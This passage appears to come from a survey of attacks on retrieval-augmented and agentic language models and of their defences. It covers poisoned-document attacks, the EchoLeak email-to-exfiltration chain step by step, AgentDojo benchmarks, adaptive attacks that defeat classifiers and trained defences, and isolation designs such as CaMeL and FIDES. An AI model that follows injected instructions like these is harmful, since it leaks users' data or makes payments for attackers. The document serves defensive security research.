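CamoDocs attacks the clustering stage by joining pieces of false text to pieces of relevant, harmless text, then changing words in the harmless part to push the documents' vectors apart. Against TrustRAG on HotpotQA, this raised attack success from 9% to 29%, and pushing the vectors apart accounted for 17 of the 20 points. With random word changes, attack success reached only 16%. The altered text reads badly, even after a step that favours more natural words, so a person would probably notice it. But about 71% of attacks still succeeded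 against a filter based on a language model.

TrustRAG resisted CamoDocs better than the other six defences Jung and colleagues tested, but they found that it could do so by discarding useful evidence. They ran it on NeoQA, a benchmark about fictional events that no model could have learned in training. Even without an attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% that a model scored with no documents. The HotpotQA results therefore overstate how well this kind of defence works.

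The seven defences did not include RAGSentinel, and its performance against CamoDocs is hard to predict. Spreading the malicious documents apart shouldn't be enough to defeat it, because it looks for documents far from the honest group, whether or not they are close to each other. Mixing in harmless text might help the attacker more, by bringing the malicious documents closer to the honest group. CamoDocs also plants ten documents per question, which could leave RAGSentinel without the honest majority it needs, however the malicious documents are spread or worded.

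### Answers that need several documents

Suppose the user asks whether printer A or printer B costs less over a year. One page gives the printers' prices and another gives the cost of cartridges. A model reading either page alone can only guess or say "I don't know", so counting the isolated answers doesn't help.

The measured effect of isolation on accuracy varies a lot. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, RobustRAG scored 54% without an attack, against 78% for an undefended system. Tan and colleagues found a loss of 11 points with one model and a gain of 2 with another. Bin Munir and colleagues measured 5% accuracy under attack in one run, but up to 67% in a smaller run of 30 questions after adjusting the keyword threshold. They used a simplified version of RobustRAG and could not reconcile the two results. Isolation probably lowers accuracy on such questions, but no single figure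 would describe the loss well.

Larger groups partly solve this problem. With three passages per group, the model can combine facts that happen to fall in the same group, but ten passages then make only four groups, so one malicious passage spoils a quarter of the answers. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and running RobustRAG on each, though the final answer would be safe only if the answer to every simple question was.

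*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) isolates documents only to decide which ones to use. The model answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives the whole set to the first model. On a biography-writing task without an attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 61 with RobustRAG and 81 with no defence. When the researchers planted an instruction in the lowest-ranked document, the score was 79 with ReliabilityRAG and 10 with no defence.

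This recovers most of what isolation loses in long answers, but it may not help with the two printers. In the experiments, the system dropped any document that produced "I don't know" before looking for contradictions, and that would remove a page containing half the answer.

ReliabilityRAG also has a certificate. If the contradiction checker is perfect, the system keeps exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half are malicious. With an imperfect checker, the proof allows at most a fifth to be malicious, and the chance of letting one through shrinks as the number of documents grows. The proof also limits the checker's errors. With eight honest documents and two malicious ones, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The checker that Shen and colleagues used makes errors on about 9% of an ordinary benchmark. The benchmark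 tests a different task, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to assume that the checker meets the 6% limit.

### When malicious documents outnumber useful ones

Suppose six pages describe printer C as double-sided and four describe it as single-sided. The malicious pages could be either the six or the four. If the text is identical in both cases, any method that uses only the text, however good its statistics, must give the same answer in both and so be wrong in one. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person could not answer reliably from such passages.

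To supply most of the relevant evidence, an attacker only has to outnumber the useful documents, and many retrieved documents aren't useful. If ten documents include three malicious ones, two that answer the question and five that are irrelevant, the attacker has a majority of the relevant evidence with 30% of the documents. Some proofs need more than a simple majority of benign documents. Tan and colleagues' certificate, for example, requires more than half of the subsets to be free of malicious documents. With subsets of three drawn from eight documents, one malicious document leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20, so the certificate covers at most one malicious document.

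Bin Munir and colleagues report an apparent exception that depends on how the attacker words the planted documents. They planted up to 20 documents per question, and attack success stayed at 4% on a sample of 25 questions. Their filter removes documents that open with the user's question, as PoisonedRAG's do, but an attacker need not write them that way. When the attacker paraphrased the question, success against the same two filtering layers was 32%.

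A defence can do better with information from outside the documents, such as search rank (if attackers find it hard to reach the top results), the model's own knowledge, or provenance, a verifiable record of where each document came from. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) applies provenance to agents' memories. A server attaches a cryptographic signature to each memory when the agent writes it, and the agent later ignores anything unsigned. This cut the success rate of attacks that insert entries directly into the database from 93–100% to zero.

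Signatures don't stop a legitimate user who gets the agent to write and sign a false memory. For that case, Sharma's system retrieves 20 entries, draws five at random, answers from those five, and repeats this five times. One malicious entry has a 5/20 chance of being in each draw. It must appear in at least three of the five draws to win a majority, and the probability of that is

10(¼)³(¾)² + 5(¼)⁴(¾) + (¼)⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

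The measured rate was 8.0% over 450 trials. With only 11 entries to draw from, the bound rises to 41.5% and the measured rate to 37.8%. The gaps between the bounds and the measured rates are far smaller than RobustRAG's because the attack usually works once its entry is drawn, so the proof's assumptions are close to what happens in practice.

The majority vote needs a judge model to label each answer as correct, malicious or neither. A judge that did this reliably could reject the malicious answers without a vote. The 10.4% bound also leaves out the chance that the judge is wrong.

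## Instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

The false documents in the last two sections misled a model about the facts. Planted instructions can also replace the model's goal, as the hidden text about gift cards did to the printer agent. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, a concept that Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the chatbot's own user typed the malicious prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves documents, people with no access to the chatbot can write part of its input.

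The researchers tested hidden instructions on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Text on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see it. An attacker could also email the instructions to an assistant that processes mail automatically, or trick users into pasting them. A short instruction could make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code, but noted that text gives the attacker an advantage. An attacker has to spell out each step in malicious code, whereas a model may be able to work out the steps when given only a goal.

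### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads its whole input as one sequence of tokens. The orchestrator joins the developer's instructions d, the user's request u and the retrieved text r end to end, and the model computes

p(next token | d ⊕ u ⊕ r).

Orchestrators usually put special markers between the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But models learn this only as a tendency, and they process r in the same calculation as d and u. If the wording of r makes a harmful tool call the most likely continuation, the model will probably make the call.

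Databases have a problem that looks similar. A shop's website might build a database query by pasting a customer's search term into a line of SQL, a common database language. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can then change what the query does. Developers reliably prevent this by first sending the database a query with a gap where the search term belongs. The database works out the query's structure before it receives the search term, so whatever the customer typed can only fill the gap.

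Models have no equivalent, because no grammar settles what the instructions mean before the data arrives. Reddy and Gujral (2025) similarly argue in *EchoLeak* that developers cannot check free-form language against a fixed format the way they can check structured input. Their argument draws on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully solve the problem, because users often want the data to affect what the agent does. In one task from AgentDojo, a benchmark described below, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent must take the payee and the amount from the file but ignore an instruction in the same file to make a second payment. A rule that retrieved text may never influence an action would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying the bill.

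Injected instructions can look harmless. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to write worked answers to an algebra quiz. One version of the file contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. A filter looking for malicious content would have found none. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The test is too small to show how often this happens, but it suggests that spotting hidden text and declining to act on it are separate abilities.

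### EchoLeak, from email to stolen data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack, called EchoLeak, as a chain in which each link got past a different safeguard:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The instructions read like an ordinary business request to the recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection let them through.
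2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and the retriever selected the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email, the model put sensitive details from those documents into a web address and included the address in its answer. Copilot had a filter that removed external links, but it missed an alternative way of writing them.
4. The address was formatted as an image, so the employee's app tried to load it as soon as the answer appeared. The employee did not have to click anything.
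5. The app blocked images from unapproved sites. The attacker therefore routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetched the attacker's address and so delivered the data.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so at most the employee saw a broken image.

The data got out through the code that displayed Copilot's answers. A designer who listed Copilot's tools might have concluded that it had no way to send data out, because it could not send emails on its own. In the terms of the first section, the email replaced the goal, and Copilot was a confused deputy, using the employee's access to files on behalf of a stranger.

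Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, public disclosure followed in June, and the company reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, which is accurate only if a demonstration by researchers counts. The last three links in the chain were fairly ordinary software errors. Fixing any one of them would have broken this version of the chain, but the model's tendency to follow instructions in the email is harder to patch.

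### AgentDojo

To measure that readiness, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments with working tools: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives

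40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases.

The injected text goes where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the environment to check, for example, whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might also hijack the judge. The attack success rate means little by itself, since an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score. They therefore report it alongside the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, and the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Some of the weaker models in 2024 looked safer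 partly because they often accepted the attacker's task and then failed at it.

The main attack was a fixed message stating that the agent had to do the attacker's task first. With one attempt per case, it succeeded 45.8% of the time on GPT-4o. Addressing the user and the model by their correct names raised this to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. The paper's introduction reports a success rate under 25% against the best agents, so these figures are better for comparing wordings than as absolute rates. Success varied even more with the setting, from 92% of cases in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read, to none on a travel task that required two unrelated malicious actions.

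Those models are now old, and most of the attacks were not adaptive. The closest the study came to an adaptive attack was to try four wordings on each case and count a success if any worked. This raised the success rate by about another 10%.

### Competitions and system cards

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American government AI institutes and several laboratories. Participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and they could change their approach after a failed attempt. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model. That is an average of about 21,000 attempts per model, so the result shows that every model had a weakness, but not that the weaknesses were easy to find.

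Developers publish results from their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some cards give attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts. The table shows results for two Claude models, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's coverage of the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6.

| Model and setting | First attempt | After repeated attempts |
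|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, same setting with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |

The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would rise to 99% after 100 attempts. The measured rate was 63%, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

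The result for Opus 4.6's safeguards is weaker evidence than it looks. The figures 78.6% and 57.1% equal 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards stopped the attack in three more scenarios. The difference between the graphical interface and the coding environment is too large to be explained by having so few scenarios, so a single rate for "the model" would mislead anyone deciding where to use it.

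Later Claude models did better. Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to the June 2026 card for Fable 5, as cited by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The testers made 200 attempts per scenario, so if the 0.41% is a share of attempts, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark.

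In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 "our most robust model to date" on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anthropic released its newest models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September results describe superseded versions.

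*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI released robustness scores for its models in October of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The corresponding failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so the indirect rate is nearly 300 times the direct one. This may be because a direct attack usually sets a user's message against the developer's, and markers in the input separate the two, whereas a retrieved document is supposed to influence the answer. Without an attempt count or a description of the attackers, a robustness score is little help in estimating what a persistent attacker could do.

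Evidence on Google's newest models is more limited. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. Still, a single reproducible success would show that the model is not immune.

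These figures cannot be used to rank the three companies, because the model, task, attacker and number of attempts all differ between tests. Comparing the companies would require a method like the one in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), which comes from a 14-model study, uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time.

### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

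AI labs reduce these rates partly through training. In instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, the model sees examples in which instructions from different sources conflict. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from tools ranks lowest. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction and treating the lower-ranked one as information.

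StruQ, an academic defence from the same year, uses a program to put the instructions and the data in separate sections before they reach the model. The program marks the sections with reserved tokens and deletes any imitation of those tokens from the data. StruQ's developers also train the model on inputs whose data sections contain injected instructions, with the answer to the real request as the target.

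SecAlign trains on pairs of answers. Let x be an input containing an injection, y⁺ the answer to the user's request and y⁻ the answer to the injected one. If π₀ is the model before training and π the model during training, SecAlign minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the expression in square brackets rises from 0 to log 4.

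Both methods lower the average loss over the injections in the training set. An attacker searches all possible texts, not just that set, for one that still makes the injected answer likely, and a low average loss doesn't rule out such a text.

### What adaptive attackers did to these defences

Nasr and colleagues, whose tests of 12 defences were mentioned in the first section, ran this search. In one version, a language model proposes variations of an attack, the system scores how close each came to succeeding, and the next round starts from the best ones. In another, reinforcement learning updates the attacking model's weights. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

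Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tested, most often by imitating instructions from the system. StruQ's reserved tokens can't prevent this, because a passage can sound authoritative without using them.

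Two other defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks part of the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack on sandwiching presented the malicious actions as a required step in completing the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help much against such an attack, and may even make the false requirement look more relevant.

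Input classifiers are separate, usually small models that check text before the main model acts on it. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts resembled routine company policy, such as a rule that employees must delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. Without context, a classifier can't determine whether the company has such a rule. A classifier strict enough to block every such sentence would also block a lot of ordinary office email. In earlier tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, a detector's false alarms made the agent much less useful.

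The MELON defence runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, an instruction in the data probably caused it, rather than the user's request. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the defence. Attackers who knew how it worked could write an injection that took effect only when the agent was not summarising, which raised the success rate to 95%.

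These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. The search attack on the classifiers received the detector's confidence score after each try, and computing power was plentiful. Somebody emailing a stranger's assistant gets much less feedback, though they could practise on their own copy of the same product. The human participants had only limited information, yet they collectively broke every scenario in a subset where the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. The paper also cautions that its rates are not comparable across defences. It is best read as a set of counterexamples to claims of near-zero risk, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

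Training may still help despite these results. Nasr and colleagues note that it made image classifiers meaningfully more robust when developers generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. The fall from 2.09% to 0.41% between two Claude models, measured against adaptive attacks, suggests that a laboratory can make progress where fixed defences failed. That comparison covers only one developer and coding tasks, and the attackers may have been weaker than those in Nasr's study.

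Training agents on more injection attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research covered in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection may consist of one attack repeated in thousands of forms, so a developer who counts attacks could believe that coverage is improving even though the training data contains little that is new.

### Attacks in 2026

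Criminals have begun to use the technique. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This resembles the gift-card attack on the printer agent. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that cybercriminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. Ordinary businesses are trying it too, including the companies described earlier that Microsoft found planting recommendations in assistants' memories.

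All of this is evidence of attempted attacks. A malicious page shows what its owner wanted, but not how many agents visited it or paid. Successes are also hard to estimate from complaints, because a well-made injection, like EchoLeak, leaves the user with a plausible answer and no reason to complain. The criminals' tools matter more than the individual pages, because a single message written by hand is similar to the fixed attacks that trained models mostly resist, while a criminal who can automatically generate and test variations is closer to the attackers in Nasr's experiments.

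### Whether the problem can be solved inside the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is the most pessimistic of the main bodies and does not expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. It published David C's description of language models as "inherently confusable". OWASP's 2025 list ranks prompt injection first among threats to language-model applications, and according to Reddy and Gujral, its guidance likewise treats the flexibility of natural language as the obstacle to a fix.

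The laboratories' published results fit a more gradual view, in which each model resists better than the last. Anthropic claims progress, but not immunity, with the phrase "most robust model to date". Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who broke the 12 defences. The group wrote that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and described detectors as "useful—but limited". Debenedetti and colleagues thought in 2024 that resisting stronger attacks would probably take "significant breakthroughs" in models' ability to distinguish instructions from data, which leaves open the possibility of such breakthroughs.

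Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a solution. The fix for SQL injection works whatever the attacker types, and nobody has shown anything like that for a language model. There is good reason to doubt that training alone will provide it, because no grammar separates commands from data and in many tasks the data should guide the action. But a low failure rate can be enough for some uses. An agent that summarises news articles and has no other tools could probably tolerate a rate of 0.41%. The same rate is riskier for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can open a company's files, because senders can try as often as they like and need to succeed only once. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, observe that recent work has converged on enforcing security outside the model instead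 of training it to refuse.

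## System designs that limit what injected text can do

Even if training cannot make a model ignore every injected instruction, a developer can limit what happens when the model obeys one. The $200 limit on the printer agent's card does this, because it holds even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents could do.

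### One model reads and another acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent in two. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes values between them under variable names.

To summarise the user's latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email as VAR1, send VAR1 to the quarantined model, store the summary as VAR2 and display it. If the email contains a command to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads the command, and that model can't delete anything.

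An attacker can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, which could persuade the user to copy private data to a website. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A user who pastes an attacker's text into a request also bypasses it.

### CaMeL

Two years later, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified another gap in this design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles such a request in four steps:

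1. The privileged model writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. It has seen only trusted information, such as the request and the descriptions of the tools.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the quarantined model whenever the plan needs something extracted from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
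4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

For Bob's document, the plan would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
title    = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
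send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the policy for sending email allows any known contact who has permission to read the attachment, and otherwise asks the user. An attacker who can edit the notes might try three things:

| Edit to the notes | Two models only | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Add a command to forward the whole inbox | Fails, because the plan has no such step | Fails for the same reason |
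| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | The attacker receives the document | The interpreter stops and asks the user |
| Name a different document that Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong document | Bob receives the wrong document |

The second edit exploits the gap that Debenedetti and colleagues found. The attacker changes where an existing tool call sends the document, without adding a new call. CaMeL catches this because the address still carries the label of the notes it came from and doesn't belong to a known contact.

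The third edit gets past CaMeL although every label is accurate. The labels record that the document's name came from the notes, but not whether Bob asked for that document. A stricter policy could reject any document name taken from untrusted text, but it would also reject the legitimate request, because the name appears only in the notes.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the main property precisely. A system has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Write P(u) for the program that the privileged model produces from request u. The guarantee is that, for every text r an attacker could plant,

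the tool calls follow a path through P(u), and each call satisfies its policy.

The planted text can still influence which branch of the program runs and what values go into the calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise concludes that in agents with two models, an injection cannot add a call but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

A fixed plan closes the goal route described in the first section but leaves the belief route open. Suppose the printer agent's plan is to read three product pages, extract the price and specifications from each, and order the cheapest suitable printer. Hidden text telling the agent to buy gift cards has no effect because the plan has no step for buying them. But if the page for printer C falsely lists double-sided printing, the agent still buys C.

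The guarantee also depends on the trusted inputs being trustworthy. A deceptive tool description could corrupt the plan before the interpreter runs any of it.

The labels can also miss information that a plan reveals through its actions. Suppose a plan sends the company's lawyer a standard reminder only if some confidential notes mention a merger. The reminder contains no text from the notes, but anyone who sees it can infer that the notes mention a merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) identifies a related gap in CaMeL's tracking. When the program skips a branch, the interpreter never labels the values that the branch would have changed, even though they now reveal that the program skipped it. Garby considers a single leaked bit unremarkable, since most systems that track information tolerate that much. A plan that repeats such a branch many times could leak more.

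### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses similar labels but lets the model plan one step at a time. Information-flow control means labelling data and restricting where it can go. In FIDES, every piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who could read all the sources may read it.

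Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant answering Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails has the permitted readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the assistant cannot send it to Marco without asking. No attacker is involved here, and the same check would also stop an injected instruction to send Marco the figures.

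FIDES combines two kinds of policy. An action with serious consequences is allowed only in a trusted context, and data may go only to people permitted to read it. If the planning model read an untrusted email directly, its context would become untrusted, and the first policy would then block most useful actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in a variable, much as Willison's controller does, and lets a quarantined model answer questions about it.

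The system can limit those answers to a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries at most three. Suppose the user asks the agent to add any meeting requests in the inbox to the calendar. The planning model can receive only a yes or no on whether there is a request. If there is one, the planning model has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar. An attacker can still cause a false calendar entry, but a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction to the planning model.

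Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can prevent direct flows of confidential data to places where an attacker could read it. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls, as in the merger example. Preventing such inferences would require forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had accessed confidential data.

### Simpler patterns

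Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including Willison's two models and CaMeL's program. The other four are easier to build and suit narrower jobs.

An *action selector* translates a request into one of a few predefined actions, such as sending a customer the link to their last order. It never receives the action's result, so text injected there can't affect it. In *plan-then-execute*, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, text injected into the calendar can change the message but not the recipient.

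In *map-reduce*, a separate model examines each document and returns something simple, such as whether the file is an invoice. Another step combines the answers, as RobustRAG did with retrieved passages. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved that by submitting a real one.

*Context minimisation* is for cases where the user is the attacker. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the system can turn the message into a database query for current offers, then delete the message before the model writes its reply.

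### What isolation costs

Costa and colleagues measured how FIDES affects task completion on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces described earlier. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked. The last column gives the share of tasks for which the sequence of tool calls needed depends on the data.

| Environment | No defence | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Data-dependent tasks |
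|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

On average, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same policies, the comparison that Costa and colleagues emphasise, but about 34 points lower than that of an agent with no defence. The losses were largest in banking and Slack, where many tasks depend on data. GPT-4o's trouble with variables caused some of the remaining loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

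The FIDES paper reports that 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. This result depended on the researchers labeling as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. Developers outside a benchmark have to work out in advance which fields an attacker could write to, and missing one could let an attack through.

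Measurements of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary more. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full AgentDojo run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that keeps the usual loop of calling a tool and reading the result, completed 59. CaMeL might have done better if its own developers had set it up.

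Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in teams of agents running on five models, some much newer. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points, but by 13.4 points with the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They first had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it never sees.

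In security tests, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5's rate was already zero without it. CaMeL could still be useful for GPT-5.5, because the benchmark did not include the stronger adaptive attacks that have broken other defences, but the main reason to use it with such a model is now its security guarantee. In every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as an instruction. An extension called multi-CaMeL sends such text through a separate channel, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

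Isolation also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planning model the full history at every step.

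### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests can't be turned into a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to do whatever tasks are on a to-do list, the privileged model can't choose its tools before the list is read. FIDES can let the quarantined model select from a few permitted tasks, but the agent still can't do any others. Costa and colleagues left these limited-format answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the table doesn't show how much they help.

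An agent that operates a screen has this difficulty at almost every step, because it cannot predict what the next page will look like. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write branches in advance for situations it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the isolated agent completed 28% of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts at each.

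Those branches allow a new kind of attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their examples, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site. The attack doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the click was in the plan. Policies on clicks are also hard to write, since the same click can open a preview on one page and submit a payment on another.

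In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fixed plan helps against such attacks. The attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 of 74 against the isolated agent, which had a fixed plan but no data policies, so the plan alone gave almost no protection. Their own system, COBRA, blocked all 74. For each branch, COBRA fixes in advance which sites the agent may contact and, where possible, which operations and values it may send. It then checks the agent's outgoing web requests instead of its clicks.

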